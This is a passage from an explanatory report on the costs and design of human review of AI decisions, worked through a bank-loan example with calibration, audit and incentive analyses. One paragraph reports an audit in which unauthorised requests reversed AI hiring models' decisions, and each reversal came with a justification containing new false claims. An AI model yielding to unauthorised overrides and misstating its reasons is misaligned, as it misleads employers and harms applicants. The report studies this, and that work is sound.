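The same reasoning applies to parts of a file. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a simpler rule for systems that read figures from documents. In the notation used here, checking a figure pays when

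p > r + c/L

where r is the chance that the figure is still wrong after someone has checked it. Suppose a check costs $5 and leaves 1% of figures wrong. If a misread figure costs $500 to put right, checking pays when p is above 2%, but if it costs $50, p has to be above 11%. A firm that sends every figure below 95% confidence to a person will therefore check too many unimportant figures and too few important ones.

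When staff don't have time for every review that would save money, they should start with the cases where review saves the most after its cost, which aren't always the largest. The careful reviewer saves $315 on the $20,000 loan with a 4% error rate, but the bank loses $46 by reviewing a loan three times the size with a 1% error rate. Many firms set review thresholds by amount because it is easy to see, but the error rate can matter more.

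### What a review really costs

The cost of a review, c, includes the delay to other work as well as the reviewer's wages. *Queue & AI* (2026) models work in which people check AI drafts, and time spent on one draft makes every other task in the queue wait. If each $50 review delays other borrowers enough to lose $30 of business, c is $80 and the break-even rate in the loan example rises from 1.4% to about 1.7%. Delays cost the most when the office is busy, so a review policy that saves money in a quiet month may not do so at the end of the quarter.

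*The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, compares the cost of checking an output with the cost of producing it. Checking a figure against the accounts takes far less work than typing in a whole set of accounts, so a system that extracts figures can save money even if a person checks every one. But a manager who has to redo a credit analysis to check it saves very little work. A bank may do better to let the AI make the credit decision, if its error rate is low enough, or to have the manager decide without it.

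A better AI may also cost less than a reviewer. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) compared a cheaper model whose drafts were checked by an AI reviewer with a stronger model that wrote the same drafts without review. No errors got through either way, but the reviewed drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. The comparison covered only 20 sets of documents and no human reviewers. Still, a firm should find out what a stronger system would cost before it hires people to catch a weak one's errors.

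### Where expected cost is not enough

The formula works when gains and losses average out, as they do for a bank that makes many loans, but not when a single loss can end the business. Suppose a system places trades for the bank, and one trade in a thousand contains an error large enough to bankrupt it. Over 1,000 trades, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. A reviewer who caught 60% of these errors would reduce that chance to 33%, which is still too high. The bank needs limits that prevent any single trade from bankrupting it, such as a cap on trade size.

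Irreversible decisions need similar care. The bank can grant a wrongly refused loan the following week, but it may never recover money sent to a fraudster. Sometimes the bank can make a decision reversible, for instance by holding a large transfer for a day or paying out a loan in stages. This lowers L and may help more than requiring another person's approval.

Errors can also repeat or spread. One manager with an odd prejudice affects one branch, while a fault in a model affects every application the bank receives. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models agents whose actions build on earlier ones. Let a be the share of actions that take effect without review, h the expected harm from one of them, and β the strength with which errors spread. The expected cost per action is then

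(1 − a)c + a·h·(1 + βa)

If errors don't spread (β = 0), the best policy is to review every action when h is greater than c, the cost of a review, and none when h is smaller. If errors do spread, each unreviewed action makes the others more dangerous, so reviewing some of them can be worthwhile even when h is smaller than c. In the paper's example, h is a third of c, yet the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions.

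Reviewing more files one at a time may not reveal a repeated fault. In the bank's test of its own system, for example, no single refusal would have shown that applications sent at night did worse. Someone has to compare many cases and have the authority to stop the system when a pattern appears. Multiplying the cost of one error by the number of cases may also understate the damage, since a thousand customers harmed in the same way can bring a lawsuit that one customer would not.

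A firm may not know p, for example when it has just changed models or entered a new market. In the loan example, unnecessary review costs at most $170 a case, which is what the bank would pay if the AI never made a mistake. If the AI were wrong 10% of the time, leaving out the careful reviewer would cost $1,042 a case. It therefore makes sense to review until the bank has tested the system well enough to estimate p. The reviewers' corrections are a poor estimate because they leave out the errors the reviewers missed.

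Some decisions, such as how to measure productivity in Anthropic's trial, have no right answer, so the formula doesn't apply to them. A board that cares which measure its analysts use has to choose it before the AI does the calculation, because the choice is hidden in the calculation by the time the board receives the finished report.

### Accuracy and accountability

The only reason given so far for involving a person is to prevent losses. Many people think a person should make some decisions even when a machine would decide better. Cox (2026), a law professor, calls people who hold this view humanists and their opponents machinists. Machinists rely on what Cox calls the Better Decision Argument, which holds that the principles people cite in favour of a human decision support a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better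 Decision* (2024) takes the machinist side.

The argument for delegation is stronger than it may sound to people who dislike being judged by a machine. If human deciders make 34 more errors per thousand, as the fact-checking researchers predict for their task, those errors affect real applicants. A business owner who loses a factory because of a manager's mistake gains little from knowing that the manager was human. The reasons people give also don't always match how they decided. The estate agents, for example, followed the listing price but denied it. Cox adds that human judges sometimes don't know what they ought to do, which is a reason to doubt arguments that defend human decisions on the ground that people can explain them.

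Humanists reply that a decider owes the person affected more than accuracy. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that when someone's fundamental interests are at stake, especially life or liberty, it can be unjust for a machine to decide, even if experts agree that it decided correctly. On this view, respect for the person's dignity requires a moral agent who takes ownership of the decision, so a more accurate model doesn't solve the problem.

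It is hard to say which business decisions are serious enough to need human review. Few concern life or liberty, and it would be a stretch to call an automated refusal of a car loan an affront to human dignity. But being dismissed from a job can cost someone a home, and *The right to human decision* includes housing loans among its examples. The paper reports that governments in much of the world have endorsed some form of human review for important automated decisions, though this doesn't establish what the law requires.

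*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues that the ability to explain a decision is what ultimately matters. It therefore advises against uses of AI that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check outputs. It accepts AI in other roles, even for high-risk decisions and even if nobody can see how the system works. For example, a credit manager could have the AI extract the figures and look for evidence against a provisional view. The manager would still make the decision and could explain it to the manufacturer.

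That argument counts against the most common compromise, in which the AI recommends and a person signs. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that operators who defer to a system fail in their duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high. A manager who signs because the AI's explanation reads well has not judged the manufacturer's case, so the manufacturer still has nobody who can answer for the decision. Nor does the signature make the decision more accurate. Machinists and humanists disagree about who should decide, but both have good reason to object to a reviewer who mostly defers.

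People still disagree about how much accuracy to give up to have a human decide, and who should bear the cost. A bank can at least use the formula to calculate that cost. In the loan example, reviewing a refusal costs the bank $530 more than it saves. A bank could decide that this is a fair price for giving every refused business a person to argue with, but it should know that it is paying this price, and that some of the money goes on bad loans that its reviewers approve by mistake.

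The bank could pay much less by having a person reconsider only the refusals that applicants contest. If one in twenty refused applicants appealed, the cost would average about $27 per refusal at the same rates. The average would probably be lower still, since applicants with a good case have more reason to appeal and may bring evidence that the AI didn't have. But some people with a good case won't appeal, because they don't know they can or assume they would lose.

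The machinist argument seems stronger when a mistake would do the applicant little harm and another lender is easy to find. It is weaker when people disagree about what a good decision would be, because they would have to settle that disagreement before anyone could show that the AI's decisions are better.

### Matching decisions to arrangements

| Type of decision | Example | Arrangement that suits it |
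|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are cheap to put right and the error rate is below break-even | Sorting routine invoices | Delegate, with audits |
| The AI is better than staff overall but unsure of some cases | Small consumer loans | The AI decides when it is reliably confident; people decide the rest |
| Checking takes much less work than producing | Figures copied from accounts | A person reviews every item that is above break-even |
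| The error rate is above break-even and reviewers have shown that they catch errors | Approvals of business loans | A person reviews every case |
| Staff know things that are not in the data | A loan that depends on a contract or a site visit | A person decides first, then compares with the AI |
| One mistake could be ruinous or irreversible | Very large payments or trades | A person decides, within hard limits and with a delay where possible |
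| The same fault would affect thousands of cases | Insurance pricing, résumé screening | Audits that compare groups of cases, and someone with authority to stop the system |
| The error rate is unknown | A new model or a new market | A person decides first, then compares, until the firm has an estimate |
| The answer depends on values | Which customers to serve, how to measure success | People choose in advance; the AI works out the consequences |
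| The decision could seriously harm someone who has no easy alternative | Home loans, dismissals | A person with time and authority decides and gives reasons, or at least hears appeals |

Many decisions fit more than one row. Résumé screening affects thousands of people in the same way and can also leave one of them without a livelihood, so an employer may need both audits and appeals.

Whether to refuse the manufacturer depends on how long its large customer is committed for, which the manager can find out but the AI can't. That is a good reason for the manager to make this decision, preferably before reading the AI's three paragraphs. By the bank's own figures, reviewing the refusal is worthwhile only if the AI gets more than about a fifth of its refusals wrong, but those figures are for a reviewer who only reads the file.

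## How can a firm tell where its AI is reliable?

The bank can't apply its break-even rates, 1.4% for approvals and about a fifth for refusals, until it knows how often its AI is wrong. It needs a separate figure for each kind of application, because an average over all of them can mislead. Suppose it checks 1,000 approvals that the AI recommended and finds 20 bad loans (all figures invented):

| Type of loan | Approvals | Wrong | Error rate |
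|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals for existing customers | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |
| New loans to established firms | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| Loans to start-ups | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

The overall rate is above break-even, so a bank that relied on it would review every application, including 800 renewals that aren't worth reviewing. The overall rate also depends on the mix of applications. If renewals rose to 2,000, it would fall to about 1.2% without the AI improving, and the bank might stop reviewing loans to start-ups, a fifth of which go bad.

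The bank should sample each type separately, since 200 files drawn at random would include only about ten start-ups. If it wants an overall rate, it should weight the results by the size of each type. It should choose the types before it looks at the errors, since otherwise it could pick out a group that did badly by chance.

### Calibration

Many AI systems can give a confidence figure with each recommendation. If those figures were accurate, they would tell the bank which files to check. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right, so a well-calibrated system that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. To test this, the bank groups the same 1,000 approvals by the confidence the AI stated:

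| Stated confidence | Approvals | Wrong | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 2 | 99.6% |
| 99% | 300 | 6 | 98% |
| 98% | 150 | 6 | 96% |
| 95% | 50 | 6 | 88% |

The system is overconfident in every row, by about one percentage point on average. Its stated confidence would mean eight or nine bad loans, but there were 20. In the second row, the stated confidence implies an error rate of 1%, which is below break-even, but the true rate is 2%, which is above it. When the acceptable error rate is this low, a slight miscalibration can reverse the decision about whether to review.

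Language models tend to be overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88%, but 79% of their answers were right. The gap was widest on hard questions. On questions that asked for a person's age at death to within a year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance of being right was 9.6%. On easy questions, such as science trivia, most of the models were underconfident. A bank therefore can't correct a model's stated confidence by subtracting nine points every time, because that would be too little for difficult files and would worsen the underconfidence on easy ones.

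Newer models vary a great deal in how well their stated confidence matches their results. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The newest models included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model received a Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Picking among four options at random and always reporting 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent Google models in the test, had the worst score, 0.367. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so these numbers don't measure overconfidence alone.

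According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), prompting a model for more careful figures does not consistently remove overconfidence on its own, and calibration changes with the wording of the prompt. *Position* (2026) notes that calibration can also get worse after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers.

### Confidence that separates right from wrong

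A system that reported 98% confidence on each of the 1,000 approvals would be perfectly calibrated, but the bank couldn't use those scores to decide which files to check. For that, confidence has to be lower when the system is wrong than when it is right.

A model's stated confidence can be close to its accuracy on average and still do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) tested a small Google model on about 10,700 questions, nearly all of them about short passages, and it got about 80% right. The average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was only 7 percentage points. But the model used just eight different confidence figures, and a 50% cut-off let through almost all its answers, of which 82% were right. The researchers then trained a simple formula to predict from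 the model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. The formula's average gap was 22 points, but 95% of the answers it let through were right, and it let through 76% of all the correct ones.

Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor sorting. If the AI turns out to be right on 90% of the files it marked 60%, the bank can relabel them as 90%, but relabelling can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same mark. The experiment used only one very small model, though. The formula also did only modestly well on kinds of question it hadn't been trained on, so a firm would have to train such a score on its own files. Many commercial models don't expose their internal activity. For such cases, Alves and Vermeersch trained a score on the text of the questions and answers, which worked less well but still beat the model's own figures.

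A firm can also measure an AI's confidence by asking it the same question several times. A loan that the AI recommends approving in all ten runs is probably safer than one it approves in six. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant in which the firm changes the input slightly and checks whether the answer changes. Repetition may help most with small models, which, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time whether they are right or wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports that combining repeated answers with stated confidence can also help. But every extra run costs money, and agreement shows only that the system is consistent, since a model that overlooks a contract clause once may overlook it in every run.

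The bank should treat all these figures as raw scores and check how often the AI has been right at each score. If the AI was right on 98% of earlier renewals with a given score, then 98% is the bank's best estimate for the next renewal with that score. That record is a better guide than a reader's impression, since a long answer can make an AI seem more accurate than it is.

### Choosing how much to automate

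With a useful score, the bank can practise selective automation, which means letting the AI decide the files it is most likely to get right and sending the rest to people. The bank ranks closed files from most to least confident, then plots the error rate among the automated files against the share automated. For the 1,000 approvals, the plot would have four points:

| The AI decides files with confidence of | Share automated | Error rate among automated files | Error rate in the files just added |
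|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 99% or more | 80% | 1.0% | 2% |
| 98% or more | 95% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Any level | 100% | 2.0% | 12% |

Next, the bank sets the cut-off. If it allows at most 1.4% of automated approvals to be wrong, it will automate 80% of the files. But that limit applies to the average, and the 300 files in the second row have an error rate of 2%. At the costs in the previous section, reviewing them would save about $72 each, or $21,700 in all. To save the most money, the bank should automate only the groups with error rates below break-even, which here make up half the files.

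Finally, the firm tests the cut-off on files it didn't use to choose it. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure with 16 AI systems that answered questions from hospital records, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured after a scan. They chose each system's cut-off on 375 cases and tested it on another 375. They aimed for 76% correct overall, including the cases sent to people, and assumed that people would get 90% of those right.

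GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones, so it met the target with 29.6% of cases sent to human review, compared with 39.2% for GPT-5.4. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed that GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review. Across the 16 systems, accuracy had practically no correlation with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence figures and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person.

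GLM-5.2's result shows why the second set of cases matters. It scored 76.2% on the new cases, just above the target, with only 10.9% going to review. But allowing for chance, its true score could have been as low as 72.5%, so it failed. A cut-off usually looks a little better on the cases used to choose it. When Chatrath and colleagues aimed five points above the target at the first stage, 95% of policies passed the second, compared with 46% without the margin. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* adds that a firm must not relax the cut-off after seeing the test errors.

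This study did not measure reviewers' accuracy. By its calculations, Sonnet 5 would pass if reviewers got at least 67.7% of the referred cases right, while GPT-5.4 would need 80.5%. Most referrals may also be unnecessary. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) calls referred cases that the model would have got right "lost value". If the bank automated half of its 1,000 approvals, 482 of the 500 files it sent to reviewers would need no correction.

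### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Stopping where review begins to pay is an old idea. In 1970, Chow worked out when an automatic classifier should decline to answer. As Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, state the rule, the system should refer a case when the expected loss from deciding it is greater than the cost of referring it. If a mistake costs 1 and a referral costs c, this becomes

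refer if 1 − P(most likely answer) > c

In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2, so the system answers yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no when it is below 20%, and refers everything in between. Franc and colleagues proved that a firm should use the same kind of rule whether it starts from the cost of a referral, a maximum error rate or a minimum share to automate. The firm ranks cases by expected loss and refers those above a cutoff, and only the cutoff depends on the starting point. Unlike Chow's rule, the break-even formula accounts for a reviewer who misses errors and adds new ones.

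Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that when the probabilities contain errors, separate cut-offs for different classes do better than the rule. The bank might set one cut-off for renewals and a stricter one for start-ups, though each needs enough past files to support it.

Hendrickx and colleagues also distinguish ambiguous cases from novel ones. A company with mixed accounts is ambiguous, and a good confidence score will be low for it. But the score may be high for no good reason when the case is novel, such as a company in an industry the bank has never lent to. The bank therefore needs a separate check for files that don't resemble its past ones.

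A confidence cut-off also ignores whether the person would do any better. Learning to defer is a way of training a system to take this into account. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), the system learns both how to decide a case and who should decide it, using the expert's own past decisions. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the ideal policy, which is to refer a case if

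P(the person is right on this case) ≥ P(the AI is right on this case)

If the AI is 65% likely to be right about a new restaurant, and the bank's loan officers are right about restaurants only 60% of the time, the AI should decide the case. But if it is 90% likely to be right about the manufacturer, and an officer who has read the customer's contract would be right 97% of the time, the officer should decide. A cut-off at 80% confidence would get both cases wrong, sending the restaurant to an officer and leaving the manufacturer to the AI.

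*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) extends the method to a team by predicting where each member goes wrong and limiting how many cases each receives. People's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases correctly cleared (specificity) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Their system tracks an expert's recent accuracy and sends fewer cases when it drops. It beat standard methods in tests with simulated experts, but it needs fairly prompt feedback on whether the expert was right, which is seldom available for loans.

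### How many audits are enough?

Once the AI decides some files alone, the bank has to learn about its errors from audits. Suppose auditors check n randomly chosen outputs and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the error rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The bank needs about 214 error-free audits (3/0.014) to show with 95% confidence that the AI's error rate is below 1.4%.

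Even a system with an error rate of 0.5% has only a 34% chance of getting through 214 audits without an error. The bank can use a larger sample and allow a few errors, since the upper limit on the error rate is about 4.7/n after one error in n audits and 6.3/n after two. With 500 audits, it can accept two errors (6.3/500 is about 1.3%), and a system with a 0.5% error rate would pass 54% of the time. If the true rate is 1%, the bank would need about 2,500 audits to show that the rate is below break-even.

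An audit that finds no errors can still miss problems. If start-ups are 5% of approvals, 214 random audits will include about 11 of them, and even if all 11 are error-free, the error rate for start-ups could still be as high as 24%. The formula also assumes that files are independent. Chatrath and colleagues warn that cases from the same customer or site can share a cause of error, so 214 loans from one branch provide less evidence than 214 from across the bank.

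The audit's result applies only to the conditions in which the bank ran it. Loans approved in a good year are weak evidence of how the AI will judge borrowers in a recession. Chatrath and colleagues would repeat the whole test for a new model version, because it is in effect a new decision-maker. If the bank changes only its costs or its target, it can recalculate from the results it already has.

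Refusals are harder to audit because the bank never sees how those loans would have turned out. The bank could ask a panel of experts to decide the same files, but this would only measure how often the AI agrees with the experts. Or it could lend to a small random sample of the applicants the AI refuses. If the bank loses $20,000 on a bad loan and earns $4,000 on a good one, and 90% of those refusals are right, each test loan would cost it $17,600 on average. Smaller test loans would cost less, but the bank would learn less about large ones.

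Auditors also miss errors and, like the physicians in the skin-diagnosis study, may defer more to the AI if they see its answer first. If auditors catch only 60% of errors, a true error rate of 1.4% will look like 0.84%, and the bank needs 357 apparently clean audits instead of 214. The bank can estimate auditors' detection rate by planting known errors, and it should have them decide each case before they see the AI's recommendation or explanation.

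### An audit of AI hiring systems

An employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Roy, Majumdar and Deb avoided this problem in *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026), an audit from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, by making résumés whose relative quality they already knew. For each of 14 jobs in fields such as software, law and medicine, they started with a résumé that contained exactly the required qualifications. They then made 14 variants by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones, for 210 résumés in all. Fifteen specialists checked the order of quality, with average agreement of 81%. Four publicly downloadable models each assessed every résumé 20 times, for 16,800 evaluations in total.

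When the models filled in a checklist for candidates missing three required qualifications, MiniMax-M3 detected the gaps 26% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 87%. All four models reliably detected added qualifications. For a software engineering job, the average score MiniMax-M3 gave the candidate fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100 when three required qualifications were removed, but it still shortlisted the candidate every time. An employer who saw only the yes-or-no recommendation would have missed the change.

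The same score meant different things in different models. The cut-off that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73, so an employer who kept a cut-off of 60 after changing models could end up with a very different shortlist. All four models also chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two chose it less than half the time when it came first.

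Caste-associated surnames had no statistically significant effect on average, but individual scores could differ sharply. GPT-OSS-120B gave a score of 55 to a candidate with a surname from a protected caste group and 78 to a candidate with a comparison surname, although both lacked the same two qualifications. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction, so some of this may be noise, but an applicant can still miss out on an interview because of it.

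Roy and colleagues also tried to override the models' decisions with unauthorised requests. In all 93 cases where a request reversed the decision, the justification contained a new fault, such as stating that a candidate met a requirement when the résumé didn't show it. New faults appeared in only 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision didn't change. An auditor who read a faulty justification without checking the résumé might not notice the problem.

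The résumés were synthetic, and the audit didn't test whether the candidates the models scored highest would do well in the job or how recruiters would use the scores. Roy and colleagues advise employers to run a pilot for each job profile and to reassess the system whenever they change the model, prompt, screening rules or permissions.

### Widening delegation in stages

The bank can start with little delegation and add more as it gathers evidence. Its plan for approvals might look like this:

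| Stage | What the AI decides alone | Audits | What the bank needs before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; staff decide first, then compare | Every file | A cut-off for renewals that passes on fresh files |
| 2 | Renewals above the cut-off | Half of these renewals | At most 2 errors in 500 audits |
| 3 | All renewals | A tenth, with more from the newly added files | At most 2 errors in 500 audits of the newly added files |
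| 4 | Also new loans to established firms, above their own cut-off | Half of the new loans, a tenth of renewals | No further stage planned; start-ups stay with staff |

At each step, the bank needs evidence from the files it would add, because a good record on renewals doesn't show that the AI can judge a new customer. The bank should also limit how often it repeats a test. A system exactly at the break-even rate has about a 3% chance of passing any one test by luck, but about a 30% chance of passing at least once in a year of monthly tests.

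Narrowing delegation should take less evidence than widening it. At the break-even rate, the bank would expect 7 errors in 500 audits. It could widen delegation after 0 to 2 errors, change nothing after 3 to 7, and bring back review for that type of loan after 8 or more. A system with a true error rate of 1%, which is below break-even, would still make 8 or more errors about 13% of the time, but unnecessary review usually costs the bank much less than leaving a faulty system unchecked.

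The bank should delegate less, whatever the error count, after even a single mistake that could ruin it or recur across thousands of files. It should do the same after a sudden change in the mix of applications or in the AI's confidence scores, because the old error rates may no longer apply. A new model version should go back to stage 1, though the bank can shorten that stage by testing the new version on closed files with known outcomes. The random audits continue at every stage because they provide the error count.

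## Why does human review turn into a formality?

Under the bank's plan, staff keep handling loans to start-ups and resume reviewing other loans when audits find too many errors. In both cases, the bank assumes that a reviewer who catches 60% of bad loans today will still catch 60% next year. Rare errors, heavy workloads, badly designed pay and fear of blame can each lower that rate, even among competent reviewers.

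### Too few errors to find

Suppose the credit manager reviews 40 recommended approvals a week. If the AI is wrong 4% of the time, a manager who catches 60% of the bad loans finds about one a week. If the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, the same manager finds about one every eight weeks. Between finds, the manager signs the approvals whether or not they read the files carefully.

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. In the model from *The Institutional Window* (2026), people learn from the AI's failures and forget when they lean on it. Their skill holds steady only if the share of cases they work through themselves, h, is large enough:

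h ≥ γ / (φp + γ)

Here p is the AI's error rate, φ is how much the manager learns from a failure, and γ is how fast skill fades. If φ is ten times γ, the manager has to work through 71% of files when the AI is wrong 4% of the time, and 95% when it is wrong 0.5% of the time. In radiology, where the AI is very good, the figure is above 90%, according to the paper.

These shares are high partly because the basic model assumes that people learn nothing from checking a correct output. That seems too pessimistic for lending, where a manager can learn a lot from a sound set of accounts. When the paper allows for some learning from correct outputs, a better AI still raises the required share, unless people learn exactly as much from checking a correct output as from diagnosing a failure.

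### What the bank would have to pay

The bank could try to buy attention with a bonus. It can't see how carefully anyone reads, so it has to pay for results. Say it pays a bonus B whenever the final decision is right, and careful reading costs the reviewer e in effort. A reviewer who signs everything unread collects the bonus whenever the AI is right, which is worth (1 − p)B per file on average. A careful reviewer also collects it on the errors they catch, which adds pdB, but gives up e. Careful reading is therefore worthwhile only if

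B ≥ e / (p·d)

If careful reading costs $2 of effort and catches 60% of errors, the amounts are:

| | AI wrong 4% of the time | AI wrong 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest bonus that works | $83 | $667 |
| How often a reviewer who does nothing collects it | 96% | 99.5% |
| Average pay per file for doing nothing | $80.00 | $663.33 |
| Average pay per file for careful reading | $82.00 | $665.33 |

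In both columns, careful reading earns exactly $2 more than doing nothing. The rest of the money rewards the reviewer for the AI's accuracy.

Bastani and Cachon, two professors at the Wharton business school, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. On a $20,000 loan with an error rate of 0.5%, $2 of a reviewer's effort would prevent $60 of expected losses, but the bank would have to pay the reviewer $665 to get that effort. A sensible bank therefore gives up on the review.

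According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, firms facing the paradox may delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept some failures, or even prefer a less reliable system. The same arithmetic can explain that last choice. Suppose a careful reviewer would catch 90% of bad loans. With an AI that is wrong 4% of the time, the bank pays about $55 a file in bonuses and loses $80 to missed errors, or $135 in total. With an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, bonuses and missed errors would cost $242 a file, so the bank drops the review and loses $200 a file, which is $65 more than with the less accurate AI.

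*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version, in which reviewers can choose any level of effort, rather than only reading or not reading, and extra effort brings diminishing returns. With a fixed payment for each correct decision, the average payment needed to sustain a given effort still grows at least in proportion to 1/p, as it does in the table, where an eightfold fall in the error rate makes the bonus eight times larger. Checking only a random sample of decisions doesn't help. The payment also rises under more complex formulas, such as a bonus that depends on a whole batch of files, but the proof then guarantees only that it rises with the logarithm of 1/p, which is much slower.

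The result depends on two assumptions that a bank should check. One is that a reviewer's pay can't fall below zero. If the bank could fine a reviewer $667 for each bad loan that got through, the incentive would be the same, and a careful reviewer would lose only $1.33 a file on average. But few people would accept such a fine for errors they miss 40% of the time even when careful.

The other assumption is that reviewers never spoil a correct output. But the careful reviewer in the earlier loan example wrongly overturns 3% of good loans. When the AI is wrong 4% of the time, that reviewer corrects 2.4 decisions in every hundred and spoils 2.9. A bonus for right decisions, however large, would then give the reviewer no reason to read carefully, because signing everything produces more right decisions. The bank still wants the review, since a bad loan costs it five times as much as a lost good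 one, so it would have to base the bonus on money saved instead.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) finds a similar effect in a model of investment projects. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, so the employer has to pay the worker more to make effort worthwhile.

### An experiment with recruiters

Attention can fall even without a formal bonus, because a reviewer may see no point in checking a system that is nearly always right. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) models a person who can either follow the AI or make an effort that guarantees the right answer. If a right answer is worth ten times the effort, the person checks whenever the chance of an AI error is above 10%. When the AI has a 15% chance of error on every case, the person checks every case and all the final decisions are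 right. But if that chance falls to 9%, the person never checks, and 9% of the decisions are wrong.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, each of whom judged 44 job applications for a software post that required mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each candidate's actual score was known. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter worked with one of three AIs or with none, and those with an AI were told how accurate it was. The main results cover the last 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

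| AI | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 72.3% | | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30 |
| Stronger | 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 85% | 19 |

The paper's abstract reports that recruiters with the stronger AI were less accurate than those with the weaker one. When answers are scored as right or wrong, the gap is one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The gap is borderline significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06) only on a ten-point scale that also counts recruiters' confidence. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which is too strong for the accuracy figures.

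The evidence for a difference in time is much stronger. Recruiters spent about 11 seconds longer on each application with the weaker AI than with the stronger one. Those with the stronger AI spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the weaker AI seems to have made people work harder than usual, and "falling asleep" isn't quite the right description.

The extra work achieved little. Recruiters rejected 47% of the weaker AI's recommendations although only 25% were wrong, so they overturned at least 22 correct recommendations in every 100. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that recruiters with the stronger AI lowered its accuracy from 85% to 74%, and that the firm would have done better without them. Collins also doubts that the accuracy gap would replicate. The instructions gave different numbers for the two AIs but also described them in slightly different words (one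 had performed "very well", the other "well"), so nobody can tell which difference mattered.

For a bank, the experiment is stronger evidence that reviewers adjust their effort based on the AI's reputation than that using a worse AI improves decisions.

### Small differences between reviewers

Two reviewers with the same AI and the same pay can behave very differently. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much work to give to an AI and how carefully to check the output. The worker's payoff changes linearly with the share delegated, so the best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing. A tiny change in ability can therefore switch a worker from one to the other.

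In the paper's illustrative example, a tiny difference in two loan officers' ability to catch AI errors changes whether they should delegate. Each officer is right 75% of the time alone, and the AI is right 65% of the time. An officer gains 8 points from a right decision and loses 6 from a wrong one. Deciding a case alone takes 1 point of effort, as does checking the AI as hard as possible. An officer who would catch 41% of the AI's errors at full effort does best to decide every case alone, while one who would catch 42% does best to give every case to the AI and check it at about three-quarters effort.

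Now suppose an officer gives up 2 points to decide a case alone. An officer who would catch less than a quarter of the AI's errors at full effort does best to delegate everything and check nothing. The officer is better off, but the share of right decisions falls from 75% to 65%. Officers in this model aren't lazy or biased, and they know how good the AI is, but those who are poor at checking gain too little from it to justify the effort.

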